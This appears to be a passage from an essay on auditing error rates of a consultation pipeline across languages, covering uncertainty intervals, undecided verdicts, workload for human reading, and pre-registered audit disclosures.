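The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact findings that rest on weak evidence or unsupported assumptions. *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) lists six such practices, and at least three of them could easily occur in a language report. One is conventional certitude, which *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (Hullman, 2022) describes as presenting estimates as if they were the truth because people have always done so or because readers expect it. An auditor who prints "25%" for S because the template has room for one number is doing this. Another is duelling certitudes, as when a supplier and a campaign group publish exact error rates that contradict each other. A third is wishful extrapolation, which would include vouching for T based on results from A.

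Manski argues that stronger assumptions can produce stronger findings from the same data, but the findings are then only as credible as those assumptions. For S, the first pooled interval is much narrower than the direct one only because of the assumption that S resembles the other languages. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski considers the suggestion that incentives tempt researchers to report exact figures. An auditor faces a similar temptation if clients prefer a confident report to one full of undecided verdicts.

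The strongest objection is that wide ranges give people an excuse to do nothing. According to a National Academies publication, the tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. A supplier could cite the interval for S and say that nobody has proved that its pipeline fails. Speakers of S might get a translator much sooner if commissioners saw a plain "25%".

But an authority that acts on single figures will also see "0%" for T and may close its telephone line. Overconfidence can also reduce trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022) reports a randomised trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. Trust in a government representative generally fell when a vaccine turned out to be less effective than first stated, but it fell less among people whose first message had included the uncertainty. That message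 combined a range with an explanation, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

The supplier's argument also depends on what the authority does when the verdict is undecided. If the pipeline stays in use unchecked, uncertainty benefits the supplier and speakers of S bear the risk. But if the authority has agreed in advance that people will read every contribution in an undecided language, a wide interval creates more work, which gives the supplier a reason to help gather evidence.

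### What an undecided verdict should trigger

Having people read every contribution is usually practical in the languages that need it most. An audit can show less about the pipeline in a language with fewer participants, but reading everything there instead of using the pipeline also takes less time. At ten minutes per contribution, reading all 240 in the twenty small languages would take 40 hours, compared with 333 hours for the 2,000 in A.

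In S and T, the auditors have already read every contribution. The authority can correct the three faulty records and ask the auditors to summarise what all 24 people said, so that its decision about online booking does not depend on the pipeline in either language. An auditor may still have missed something, so the authority could ask participants who left contact details and agreed to further contact whether the new summaries represent them correctly.

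In M, reading the other 500 contributions would take about 83 hours and show how many of the 600 participants the pipeline misrepresented, barring readers' mistakes. It might not settle how the pipeline treats speakers of M in general, because if the observed rate stayed at 8%, the auditors would need about 865 people to bring the upper limit of the interval below 10%. The authority could decide that settling the question isn't worth that much effort when the rate is so close to its tolerance, as long as it records M as undecided.

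Verdicts can also change as evidence accumulates. If the authority runs a similar consultation every year and 12 new speakers of T answer each time, three years without an error would produce 36 clean records, one more than T needs. The records can be combined only if the pipeline stays the same, because a new transcription or language model might make different mistakes. Each undecided verdict should include a review date and the name of whoever is responsible, or it may never be resolved.

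### What the auditors should disclose

Auditors make many choices that can change a verdict. Suppose they find four errors among 12 people in some language. The Wilson interval starts at 13.8%, so the language is shown to be failing, but the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 9.9%, so it is undecided. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that researchers who try many analyses and report the one with the most favorable result can greatly overstate their findings, especially with small samples. The auditors should write down the tolerance, the error rule, the interval method and the list of languages before they read any contributions. They should include this plan in the report and identify any analyses that were not part of it.

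The report should also list every language in the consultation, including any that the auditors dropped, and explain why they dropped it. If they dropped S because its reader seemed unreliable, the error rate for the small languages would fall from 14 in 240 (5.8%) to 11 in 228 (4.8%). That might be a good reason, but commissioners could not judge it if they didn't know about S.

For each pooled estimate, the report should give the prior's mean and weight, the data they are based on, and the results under at least one other reasonable prior, because even honest and skilled analysts may choose different models. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, researchers who tested one hypothesis on the same data produced 1,253 models, and greater methodological expertise did not make their results more alike.

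Planning in advance does not make a small sample more informative. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* points out that even a perfectly followed plan leaves ordinary sampling and measurement error in place. Auditors also cannot count on readers to trust their findings more because they had a plan. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, readers with doctorates rated their confidence in a finding at 70 on average when the sample was large and 43 when it was small, but telling them that the researchers had registered their plan in advance made no clear difference. A commissioner that wants these disclosures should therefore require them in the audit contract.
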